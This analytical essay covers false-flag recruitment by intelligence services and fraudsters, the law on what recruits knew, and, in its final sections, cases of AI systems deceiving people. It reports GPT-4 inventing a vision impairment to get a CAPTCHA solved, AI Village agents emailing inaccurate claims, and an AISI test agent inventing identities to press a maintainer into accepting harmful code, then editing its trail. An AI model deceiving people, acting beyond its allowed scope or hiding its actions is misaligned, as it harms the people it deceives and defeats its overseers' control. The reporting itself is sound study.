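The change is roughly what the principle predicts. A recruit who believes the caller is from the FSB might accept that the agency needs a small fire as a distraction, but she would find it much harder to believe that it wants her to blow up a Russian soldier's car. A request to track a suspect fits both the caller's supposed job and her idea of helping the police. Another, simpler explanation is that few people would knowingly carry a bomb that might kill them.

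Everything known about these women's beliefs has passed through the FSB, which chose what to release and benefits from showing Ukraine as cruel to pensioners. A suspect in custody may also say what her interrogators want. The accounts are weaker still when the bomber died. There are two versions of why a man died with two policemen in Moscow on 24 December 2025, and each would be convenient for one of the governments. Stevens describes him as probably acting on a phone scammer's orders, while sources in Ukraine's military intelligence said that he attacked in protest against the Kremlin, according to Kyiv Independent's *Moscow blast kills 2 Russian police officers tied to Ukrainian POW abuse* (2025).

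Another man killed himself and a policeman outside Moscow's Savyolovsky station in February 2026. The first official statements described the attack but not his motive, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Police officer killed in apparent suicide bombing at Moscow station* (2026). In May the FSB claimed, according to Mail.ru's news service, that three bombers, in Moscow, Stavropol and Luhansk, had believed until they died that they were working for Russian security forces. The FSB published no evidence with the claim.

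### False officers in Ukraine

In June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) warned that Russian intelligence was impersonating it to recruit Ukrainians. The SBU called this a "false flag" operation, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia impersonating Ukraine's security service to recruit saboteurs, SBU warns*. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that Russian recruiters, who had mostly sought teenagers, were now approaching the elderly too. By February 2026 recruiters were also posing on calls as military intelligence, police and anti-corruption investigators, according to an SBU warning covered in London Loves Business' *Russia spies forcing Ukrainian to burn and bomb* (2026).

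The most detailed case is in *SSU prevents assassination of Serhii Filimonov*, from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU). A woman posing as an SBU officer contacted a veteran of the war in eastern Ukraine on social media. She said that an online shop where he had bought medicines was funding Russian troops and that he was a suspect in a treason case. He received a forged summons, then an offer to drop the case if he cooperated, along with an application form to join the SBU. On her instructions he moved to Kyiv and watched Serhii Filimonov, a Ukrainian battalion commander whom she described as a traitor guiding Russian strikes on the city. After one heavy missile attack she told the veteran that Filimonov was responsible. SBU officers arrested the veteran as he came out of a building with a loaded weapon.

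On 31 July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ihor Obolienskyi, commander of the Khartiia unit, had survived an attempt on his life. The suspect was a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv. A Russian handler had posed as the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and sent him an AI-generated image of Obolienskyi on Red Square in a T-shirt with the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, according to the SBU's *SSU, National Guard, Prosecutor’s Office and National Police detain hitman*. The man came up behind the commander, and his pistol reportedly malfunctioned, according to Kyiv Independent's *Khartiia brigade commander Obolienskyi targeted in assassination attempt, Zelensky says* (2026).

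Both men apparently knew that they were supposed to kill someone. The handlers lied about who had ordered the killing and what the target had done, and in a country at war those lies were enough to recruit them. So a recruiter doesn't always have to hide that the job is a killing. He can use a cover story that makes killing seem like a duty, such as a security service hunting a traitor in wartime.

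These accounts come from the SBU, which has an interest in showing Russia as treacherous and its own officers as alert. Independent support is thin. Zelensky confirmed the attempt in Obolienskyi's case, but the press account of the deception relied on law enforcement sources. Russia has also recruited Ukrainians with money, which can cost far more than forging a treason case. In June 2026 Ukrainian officers detained two people over a plan to kill a military intelligence officer for $100,000, according to the same Kyiv Independent report.

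### The people who stopped

The woman in Sochi stopped after talking to her family, and the woman in Belgorod whom false officers had asked to take a bomb to a crowded place in 2026 reported them. Talking to someone does not always help. Elena Degtereva, a cleaner from Komsomolsk-on-Amur, made her petrol bombs in front of her son, who told her that the callers were fraudsters and stood in her way, but she pushed him aside. When the boss of Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, gave her the same warning, she replied that the callers were real FSB officers and that she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Both women thought the supposed FSB officers knew more than the people who contradicted them.

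The object itself may have helped the Sochi woman, because a strange package on the kitchen table can frighten a family. A bottle of petrol contains what the callers say it does, so a relative can object only to the story. This explanation is a guess based on a press release, and nobody has compared such cases systematically.

Mediazona's count of 187 attacks can't measure how often the callers succeed, because refusals seldom leave a record, as with the FBI's stings. Its accounts of refusal come from people who gave in later or from families. Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student in Moscow, killed himself shortly before New Year 2025. His mother said that strangers had been calling and writing to him all that day and that he had refused to carry out a terrorist attack.

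### A trained operator at a critical site

The recruits in these cases were pensioners, a clerk, a sailor and a cleaner. None of them ran a dangerous installation, so we can only infer how a trained operator would respond. Suppose someone wants a woman who works the night shift in a chemical plant's control room to cause a gas release.

A recruiter would struggle to hide from a plant operator what her act does. Huong needed no chemistry to do what she did, and the women with the "tracking devices" did not know what a tracking device looks like. The operator is trained largely to know what happens when she opens a particular valve, so she would not believe that opening it was a prank or a harmless test. The plant also records her actions and sounds alarms, and a change normally needs a written reason that her colleagues can read. Anyone who lied to her about the effect would also have to falsify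 the instrument readings and deceive her colleagues.

She is an expert only on her own plant, though, and might carry in a parcel for a friendly stranger as readily as anyone else. The Crimean icon case shows why sites search people at the door, since the search found the bomb regardless of what the woman carrying it believed.

Someone posing as an authority has a better chance with a control-room operator, because her job includes following instructions from people she has never met. Regulators, grid controllers and emergency services do call control rooms, and sometimes they want something unusual done quickly. The caller would only have to lie about who needs the valve open and why. A good operator might obey precisely because she takes emergencies seriously.

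Procedure also makes this hard. The operator can ring the regulator back on the number in the plant's directory, and if a rule requires two people to act, the caller must convince both. The false officers in Russia and Ukraine depended on secrecy, which is hard to keep in a room where operators log every instruction. A caller would have to persuade the operator that his authority overrides the log, her supervisor and the second signature. Romanovskaya put her non-disclosure agreement above her boss's advice, but she had no procedure at work for checking an order from the FSB.

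The operator is probably easiest to reach at home, where she has her money and family to worry about and no procedure to follow. A caller could spend weeks frightening her before he mentioned the plant. But she would still know from her training what the valve does, and she would have to open it in front of a colleague who had not received the calls.

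## What a deceived recruit knew, and what law and ethics make of it

The control-room operator would know what the valve does but might not know who wanted it open. A court trying such a case has to ask what the recruit knew about both the act and the sponsor. The answer is often unclear, because recruits tend to learn about the sponsor gradually, without anyone telling them.

### Degrees of knowledge

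Some recruits believe the cover story and have seen nothing that should make them doubt it. The Americans who wrote reports for Dickson Yeo may have started out this way, since he never told them that the Chinese government wanted the reports (IELR Blog, 2020). The women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam said they did not even know what they were doing.

A recruit who suspects has noticed something that doesn't fit and thinks there is a real chance that the sponsor is someone else. Such recruits helped the FBI find the thirteen websites it seized in June 2026. According to Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, an FBI official said that some targets had come forward because they found it "kind of weird" to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online payment system.

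Other recruits suspect the truth but avoid confirming it. They might avoid looking up the firm, or tell the recruiter that they would rather not hear the client's name. American courts call this wilful blindness and treat it as equivalent to knowledge, but only if it meets a narrow test. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required that a person believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who was merely careless, or who noticed odd things and carried on, doesn't meet that test.

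A recruit can also know that a secret service is behind the work but be wrong about which one. Stewart Nozette, for example, sold satellite secrets to an FBI employee he took for a Mossad officer. Finally, a recruit may work out who the real sponsor is. Recruiter and recruit may then keep up the cover story together to deceive banks, employers and relatives.

### Alexander Csergo learns who Ken and Evelyn are

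Alexander Csergo, an Australian who ran a business in Shanghai, passed through several of these states in about a year. In November 2021 a woman calling herself Evelyn contacted him on LinkedIn and said she was from a Chinese think tank. Her clients supposedly had business interests in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, according to Mediafax's *Un om de afaceri australian a fost găsit vinovat*. He wrote reports for her and a man called Ken on subjects ranging from lithium mining to German politics.

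He had plenty of reasons to be suspicious. According to Associated Press' *Australian jury convicts Sydney business consultant over deals with suspected Chinese spies* (2026), he exchanged handwritten reports for cash. Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026) reports that the pair met him in cafes and restaurants with no other customers, and that he suspected someone had cleared the cafes for the meetings. They asked for private information about AUKUS, Australia's nuclear submarine partnership with the United States and Britain. Prosecutors said he believed both worked for China's Ministry of State Security and were cultivating him as a source. He did not testify, but he told police he had assumed he was under surveillance in China.

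Csergo also deceived Ken and Evelyn, plagiarising material for the reports and inventing interviews, including one with the former prime minister Kevin Rudd. His lawyers argued that he had supplied only public information. Prosecutors argued that his contacts and the relationship itself were valuable, and the jury convicted him of reckless foreign interference in March 2026 (Bolza, 2026, *Alexander Csergo*).

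Country News' *Spiral from LinkedIn to jail time for China spy asset* reports that, at the sentencing on 10 September 2026, Judge Craig Smith found that Csergo knew he was helping Chinese operatives between May and December 2022. The judge did not find it proven that Csergo had been reckless from the moment he read Evelyn's message. He said that recognising Chinese intelligence operatives on LinkedIn "requires training on what to look for".

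The judge sentenced Csergo to three years and six months. Counting time already served, he became eligible for parole in October 2026, though his release is not guaranteed. When he returned to Sydney in early 2023, he had a "shopping list" of sensitive topics from Ken, but the judge found no evidence that he had used it to spy. Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, said the spies had wanted Csergo to target people in the intelligence community, the prime minister's office and the judiciary, among others.

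### Schultz, Moinian and Mallory

Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, is the clearest example of a recruit who suspected the truth and carried on. Soon after he received a Top Secret clearance, someone claiming to be a client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance-work website. For $200, Schultz wrote about how the United States might apply lessons from the war in Ukraine to defending Taiwan. The client, who seemed to live in Hong Kong, then asked for more sensitive material, and Schultz eventually sent at least 92 military documents for about $42,000. Prosecutors said he continued despite clear indications that the client had ties to the Chinese government. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defence information, to export offences and to bribery, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2025.

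Shapour Moinian, a former Army helicopter pilot who worked for American defence contractors, seems to have seen through his recruiter's cover story almost at once. In 2017 a person in China who claimed to work for a technical recruiting company offered him consulting work for the Chinese aviation industry. He flew to Hong Kong for a meeting and accepted $7,000 to $10,000. In his plea agreement, Moinian admitted that at this meeting and every later one he knew that the people he met worked for the Chinese government or under its direction. He had some of the money sent to his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea and repeated the cover story to her, saying it was payment for consulting. He pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of China and to lying on background questionnaires, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison.

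In February 2017, a LinkedIn contact introduced Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was short of money, to a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The academy is a real think tank, and the man was using its name as cover. When Mallory travelled to Shanghai, the man gave him a phone designed for secret messages, which a think tank rarely needs. That May, Mallory told FBI agents that he thought his contacts were Chinese intelligence officers. He presented himself as someone reporting an approach, but he had already sent his contacts a message saying that they wanted information and he wanted to be paid. A jury convicted him of conspiring to deliver defence information to aid a foreign government, of two related counts that the judge later set aside for lack of venue, and of lying to the FBI. In 2019 the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

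None of the four was ignorant throughout, but prosecutors prefer defendants whose knowledge they can prove, so these cases don't show that most recruits see through fake consultancies. The published record also doesn't clearly show any of the four taking steps to avoid the truth. Schultz may have done so, but carrying on despite warning signs is weaker evidence of this than refusing to look at them.

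### What American law requires the recruit to know

Yeo and Moinian pleaded guilty to acting as undeclared agents of a foreign government. The statute, section 951 of title 18 of the US Code, defines such an agent as someone who "agrees to operate" under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. A person who believes she works for a consultancy in Rotterdam has made no such agreement. Courts have held that a defendant need not know about the duty to notify the Attorney General, but must know he is acting for a foreign government.

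Courts have often imposed much less than the ten-year maximum. Thomas Pauken, an American who had lived and worked in China, was sentenced to two years on 1 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026).

The espionage statutes depend much more on the information disclosed. Under section 793, a person with lawful access to a defence document commits a crime by wilfully giving it to anyone not entitled to receive it. A consultant without a clearance is not entitled to it, even at a real consultancy, so an official who hands a classified paper to a fake firm can be guilty even if he believes the firm is real. For classified documents, the recruit's belief therefore matters less in law than FDD implies when it contrasts Americans who "knowingly hand over sensitive information to adversaries" with people who believe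 the consultant is real.

Section 794 covers delivering information to a foreign government or its representatives, and carries a possible life sentence or in some cases death. The defendant must intend the information to harm the United States or to help "a foreign nation", or have reason to believe that it will, so a mistake about which nation doesn't help him. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court observed that Congress had made no distinction between friend and enemy in similar wording in the espionage laws. Nozette therefore couldn't defend himself by arguing that Israel was an ally.

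Someone who writes an unclassified paper for a company she believes is genuine, and hears nothing to suggest otherwise, is unlikely to have committed any of these crimes. She may still have broken her employer's rules on outside work, and can lose her job or clearance for that.

### Two ways to punish suspicion

Britain and Australia have passed laws that apply even to people who never knew for certain whom they were serving. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service in activities that concern the United Kingdom. The defendant must know, or "ought reasonably to know", that it is reasonably possible that their conduct will do so. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison. The court must take into account what else the defendant knew, so it would expect more from a retired intelligence officer than from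 a student.

British law can convict someone who never thought of spies, if a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have. This removes the advantage of avoiding awkward questions, and prosecutors don't have to prove a suspicion that the defendant will deny. The objection is that it can make a criminal of a gullible person, and skilled recruiters choose gullible people and work hard to seem normal. The test is softened by taking account of what the defendant knew, but it still doesn't depend on what he believed.

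Australian law requires more proof of what a recruit knew than British law does. Csergo was charged under section 92.3 of the Criminal Code, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Espionage and Foreign Interference Offences in Australia*. Under the code, a person is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification, given what he knows. A jury must therefore find that the defendant was aware of the risk, although press reports that Csergo "should have suspected" his contacts make the test sound like the British one. Proof that he knew the truth also establishes recklessness, which is why a judge could sentence Csergo for a reckless offence while finding that he had known for months whom he was helping.

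The difference would matter to someone who met Ken and Evelyn in the same empty cafes, took the same envelopes and honestly thought this was local custom. A British jury could convict her if it found her explanation unreasonable, whereas an Australian jury would have to acquit her if it believed her, though it might well not.

### Charges that don't need a sponsor

The FBI cited bribery, identity theft and money laundering when it seized the thirteen websites. None of these crimes requires proof of which government, if any, was behind the sites. Bribery concerns a payment meant to get an official to act against their duty, whoever pays it. Identity theft requires only that someone knowingly use another person's identity without authority to commit or assist another crime.

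The money-laundering statute forbids sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including bribery, even if the money did not come from a crime. The Justice Department described the payments to recruits in similar terms, as money that moved from abroad into the United States to further the conspiracy.

This meant the FBI did not have to prove that the operators were working for China. Their denial that any foreign government was involved would be a defence under section 951 if it were true, or even if they sincerely believed it. It is not a defence to a charge of using a stolen identity to pay an American official for inside information.

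The same approach works against recruits. Schultz's crimes included bribery and the unlicensed export of military technical data, and prosecutors could prove both without showing who employed his client. But the court in such a case never tests the claim about the sponsor, so even after a conviction the public may have only the government's word for who the sponsor was.

### Whether the recruiter wrongs the recruit

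Criminal law is mostly about what recruits owe their country, and much less about what recruiters owe them. The argument that false-flag recruiters wrong their recruits starts from consent. A person agrees to a task as she understands it, so if the recruiter lied about a fact that would have made her refuse, she has not agreed to the task she is really doing.

The anti-communist translator mentioned earlier gives a file to a Soviet officer because he claims to serve a tougher ally. She agreed to help that ally against Moscow. He knows she has not agreed to help Moscow, because he lied to avoid asking her. He is using her work for an end she rejects, and using people in this way wrongs them. On this argument, he wrongs her even though she knew she was betraying her ministry, because her willingness to deceive the ministry was not an agreement to serve the Soviet Union.

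Not every deception undermines consent. A man who sells his bicycle to someone who gives a false name has still sold it. Writing in 2013 about sex obtained by lies, the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that deception undermines consent when it conceals a "deal-breaker", a fact that the deceived person's will is set against. That fits the translator's case well. But some deal-breakers are unreasonable. If a consultant refuses clients of a particular religion, it is less obvious that a client who hides his faith does the consultant much wrong.

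It also matters whether the recruit would have refused had she known the truth. The secretary L in the KGB's manual might have taken Soviet money, in which case the Soviets did not use her for an end she rejected. Recruiters can still wrong someone who would have agreed, because they deprive her of the chance to consider the danger. A woman who thinks she is selling information to a European firm may fear losing her job, but if she knew that a hostile intelligence service was buying it, she would probably want a much higher fee or a lawyer.

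Police stings are a harder test for this argument. Jonathan Toebbe would certainly have refused to sell reactor designs to the FBI, and the Bureau used his work for an end he rejected, his own arrest. The argument as it stands implies that the FBI wronged him, which few people would accept. The natural repair is to say that a recruiter wrongs someone only by using her for an end she is *entitled* to reject. Toebbe had no right to insist that his secrets reach a foreign navy rather than the police. Nozette's complaint is a little better, if his lawyers were right about how hard the FBI pushed him.

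### Fabre's defence of deception

If it matters which ends a recruit may reject, the recruiter's cause matters too. Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, makes that cause central in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She argues that espionage is morally justified, but only as a means of protecting people from violations of their fundamental rights. With qualifications, she accepts that intelligence officers may deceive and manipulate people to get secrets. She also holds that treason can be permissible and is sometimes a duty.

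Suppose a railway clerk's government is about to deport a minority to be killed. The clerk would never knowingly help an enemy state, so an enemy officer poses as a dissident from the clerk's own party and gets the timetables from him. On Fabre's principle, the officer may well be justified. Arguably he did not even wrong the clerk, who had a duty to help stop the killing and no right to refuse because he disliked the rescuer. I find the case for the lie persuasive here, but the clerk could be hanged, a risk he never agreed to run. So the officer seems to owe him something, such as help to escape, which he would not owe if the lie had done no wrong.

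Fabre's principle does not justify deception by a recruiter whose government wants secrets for a trade advantage or an unjust war. It is harder to say how the principle should restrain other recruiters. Defences of deception usually require that the lie be necessary, and a false flag is necessary when an honest approach would fail. But an honest approach most often fails because the recruit objects to the sponsor, so this requirement allows the lie in just those cases where it most completely overrides the recruit's will. Any real limit has to depend on how serious the threat is, and the person who judges that usually works for the government that wants the secret.

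### Whether a paid traitor can complain

A blunter reply, that someone who betrays a trust for money cannot complain about the buyer, doesn't show that the recruiter did nothing wrong. The complaint may be hypocritical, but a burglar whose partner runs off with the loot has still been cheated.

The reply is stronger if it means that the seller accepted the risk of being deceived. People who sell secrets to strangers know that the strangers may be lying, as poker players know that others may be bluffing. This seems true of Schultz, who had good reason to doubt his client and kept sending documents. Csergo has even less to complain about after May 2022, because by then he knew whom he was helping and was sending them invented interviews.

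But many recruits never entered that market. The translator acted from conviction and might have refused payment. Yeo's Army officer may have thought he was selling an opinion to a company. If so, he accepted the risk that the company would waste his time or resell his paper, but hardly the risk that it was working for Chinese intelligence. The Russian pensioners who set fire to enlistment offices thought they were helping the police.

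A recruit's complaint against the recruiter gets weaker as her suspicions grow, because she becomes partly responsible for her own mistake. Her responsibility for harm to others also grows. If an analyst sells a document to a consultancy he suspects is a front, and a sailor dies as a result, the sailor's family can blame both the analyst and the recruiter, and the recruiter's lie reduces the analyst's blame very little.

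## What AI systems have done when they needed people's help

Dickson Yeo and the callers who sent Russian pensioners to burn enlistment offices used names that they or their handlers had chosen. When an AI system takes part in a deception, it is less obvious who chose the lie. A recruiter may invent a consultancy and have a chatbot write its letters, or a company may instruct a chatbot to pose as a human with customers. In both cases, people decided to deceive. But an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, may itself decide to deceive by inventing a false identity that nobody suggested, because it needs someone's help to finish the task.

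### Consultants who typed in Chinese

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of the ChatGPT maker's reports on accounts it has banned, describes an early case. A small group of users, writing in Chinese and mostly during office hours in mainland China, had ChatGPT translate and polish messages from supposed employees of three organisations. Two, Focus Lens News and BrightWave Media Europe, sounded like news outlets. The third, Visionary Advisory Group, had a website that presented it as a geopolitical consultancy in Turkey. Elsewhere the same users described all three as fronts for collecting intelligence.

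The users translated offers to pay for classified documents and a text in which the consultancy offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic and financial policy. Yeo paid his Pentagon contact about that much for a whole report, so the rate might have made a careful analyst suspicious. OpenAI could not tell whether the users sent any of these offers, but judged from their prompts that they had limited success getting replies. Apparent sales material for the operation claimed it could recruit intelligence sources through fake social media campaigns, but OpenAI traced only nine accounts on X and one website, whose English menu still contained the Chinese for "contact us".

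The users had chosen the false identities and the questions, and ChatGPT supplied the English. The same is true of the Nimbus Hub emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes that case more cautiously than FDD's summary does, saying that the accounts "likely originated in China" and inferring only a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment". The users claimed to represent a Hong Kong consultancy but typed in the simplified characters used in mainland China. They asked for short emails that would invite state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, praise the recipient's background in government, describe the work as relaxing and confidential, and propose a video call. For one American living in Shanghai, they uploaded pictures of the person's LinkedIn profile so the email could mention it.

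One user also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video, saying the instructions had to be simple because they were for novices. ChatGPT answered with information from the software's public website. A recruiter could use such software to appear on a call as the person in the firm's photographs, but there is no evidence that this one did.

OpenAI could not establish whether the users had sent the Nimbus Hub emails and found no sign that anyone had answered them. Someone wrote to the congressional staff member in the firm's name, but no published evidence links those messages to the drafts from ChatGPT.

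OpenAI sees what its users type but not the recipients' inboxes, so it learns of a reply only if a user brings it back for help translating or answering it. A skilled recruiter with good English might never do so, and one who used a model on his own computer would not appear in OpenAI's records. OpenAI also may not learn what happens after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Status reports that the user later brought for editing suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described officers impersonating American officials to intimidate critics of China.

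### A research centre with real employees

The clearest case of false-flag recruitment in OpenAI's reports came from Russia. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a campaign in Latin America that OpenAI named Dark Clark. The campaign included a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and its countries' relations with India. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators hired researchers under the name Mia Clark, paid their salaries and directed their work.

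The researchers interviewed regional experts and wrote reports, and the centre published more than 60 articles. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They thought they had an ordinary research job, and since the centre wrote about India, they had little reason to suspect Russian involvement. Whether they would have refused a Russian employer is unknown. Some researchers in Latin America might have worked for one on an uncontroversial study of migration, but probably not if they had known it was also trying to discredit Ukraine.

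ChatGPT played a small part in this. The operators used it to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors. People did the work that made the front convincing. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, employees apparently wrote much of what the centre published. People chose the false identity, and other people went along with it for a salary, as they did for Yeo. OpenAI was quoted as calling this the most complex attempt to run a front that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

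A simpler operation two months earlier, the International Burke Institute, claimed to be an Israeli think tank and had no known recruits. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from its site, 34 were copies of real academics' work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. The operators had ChatGPT write posts advertising the site and remove wording that might identify them as Russian speakers, but hardly anybody read the site.

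The Dark Clark operators also posed as Peruvian education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine, Lautman writes. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. By the operators' own reports, some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. Head teachers are used to instructions from the education authorities, and a school event doesn't look dangerous.

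The reports deserve some suspicion because, as CNA notes, the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events appeared in the press, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This coverage is good evidence that the operators placed the story, but weaker evidence of how many schools complied.

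The same month, OpenAI banned accounts traced to Iran whose users had ChatGPT edit articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles under the names of seven journalists the users had invented. The people deceived here were editors, who gave the operators space in their publications. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a hired firm.

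Most of the activity OpenAI reports doesn't involve recruiting anyone. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes likely Chinese accounts that wrote social media comments, some of them blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The few recruitment cases involve people who used ChatGPT carelessly enough for OpenAI to notice, so these cases can't show how common the practice is.

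### A chatbot that played the receptionist

In these operations people sent the messages, but fraudsters in Cambodia let a chatbot talk to the targets. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, they advertised a dating service on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that the fraudsters had instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

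There, human staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies, and a "mentor" eventually took over to press the man into paying for a series of "missions". Judging by their messages, the fraudsters were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. If the figures are roughly right, many targets complied after first talking to a chatbot with a false identity, although humans had written its instructions and took over before the largest payments.

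These men lost money and did no useful work for anyone, so this was fraud, not recruitment. But recruitment starts with a similar conversation. A fake consultancy also has to answer many strangers, find out what each wants and pass the promising ones to someone more skilled. The automated receptionist did this in Indonesian for operators whose supervisors spoke Chinese.

In another scheme in the same report, fraudsters posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre. They offered to help people who had already lost money to scams, just as the callers in Russia had offered help with their victims' savings. ChatGPT produced fake bar association cards for the fraudsters, and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from asking anyone else for advice. The fraudsters' messages suggested that some people paid thousands of dollars, but OpenAI again could not confirm this.

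Attackers have also deceived models about whom the models were working for. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had convinced Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm.

### The worker who asked whether GPT-4 was a robot

The best-known example of an AI system lying to get a person's help is from early 2023, and OpenAI described it in its safety report on GPT-4. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had GPT-4 message a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The aim was to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

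The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The testers helped GPT-4 more than short versions of this story suggest. GPT-4 could not use a web browser by itself, so a person operated the website for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who went through the testers' notes later in 2023, pointed out that a person had also suggested TaskRabbit to the model. But GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, and a real person complied after hearing it.

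The worker's question suggests that the answer mattered, though it may have been idle curiosity. Someone who solves puzzles for strangers for a few dollars each might have solved this one for a robot too. Because the lie concerned a disability, a second question would also have been awkward. One conversation with an early version of GPT-4, a 2023 model, can't show how often such systems lie, and because testers helped, it is poor evidence of what the model could have done alone. It does show that a model with a reason to pose as a human could already think of doing so.

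### Agents that hire people and send them emails

AI agents no longer need a tester to operate the website for them. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents book people for errands software can't run. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself for hire there that month and found that much of the work was publicity for AI companies. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, supposedly as a thank-you. After applying, he learned that the flowers were a marketing stunt for a start-up that the advertisement had not named. He stopped replying, but the agent kept messaging him.

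The start-up's people presumably chose to leave its name out, since the stunt was theirs. This was closer to a headhunter's discretion than to a false flag, because Rogers learned the name before he had done anything, and he then did not comply. His case also shows why it is hard to identify the sponsor when an AI agent does the hiring. The agent wrote the messages, but the work would have served a company, and a worker on a site like this may never learn which one.

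AI Village is a project that gives several AI agents their own computers and a shared goal and lets the public watch. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Shoshannah Tekofsky, 2025) describes two weeks in which the project's Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors, inventions or possibly lies, though the models may not have checked whether their statements were true. The models had also made up most of the addresses, so most of the emails never reached anyone.

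The false claims were mainly about what the agents had made and how well it was doing. Nobody had told them to exaggerate. It is hard to tell whether they were deceiving people or being careless, but the invented addresses point to carelessness, since an agent trying to deceive would want its emails to arrive. There is little sign that recipients did what the agents asked. A charity that relied on such an email could still be misled about the value of its help, even if it knew that an AI had written to it.

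### The maintainer who refused

The most serious case so far happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government laboratory that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which AI agents were attempting a hacking exercise, and they stopped the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), investigators then found that one agent had been trying to get harmful code into a real, publicly used software project and had invented several people to help it.

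Volunteers or employees called maintainers decide which outside changes such a project accepts. The agent had looked up who they were, then used its invented identities to press one of them to approve its change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The agent also tried to contact other people directly. One member of the public who was suspicious of its code opened it only in a secure environment for dangerous files.

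AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures cover out-of-bounds behaviour of any kind, and most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so the attempt to deceive the maintainer was close to a single event.

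The agent chose the false identities. AISI wrote that it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone and that deception emerged as the agent pursued its task. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by the intended route. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

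AISI's technical paper, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves open how far the model understood that the people it was targeting were real. The agent may have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. If so, the incident is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly deceive a stranger. Either way, the maintainer would have approved dangerous code for a party he did not know existed.

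For him, this would have been recruitment under an invented flag. The fake accounts made one agent's wishes look like the opinion of several people, which takes a human recruiter some effort and an agent very little. The trick failed because maintainers are supposed to inspect a change whoever proposes it, and they can do that without knowing that the proposer is fake. AISI nevertheless warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

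Outsiders have to rely largely on AISI's own account. The institute declined interview requests from Scientific American, but GitHub, which hosted the code, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. AISI had little reason to exaggerate a failure in its own laboratory. It found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

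### How well AI systems persuade

The maintainer turned the agent down, but AI systems can be very persuasive when the request is less suspicious. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), AI systems changed minds more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

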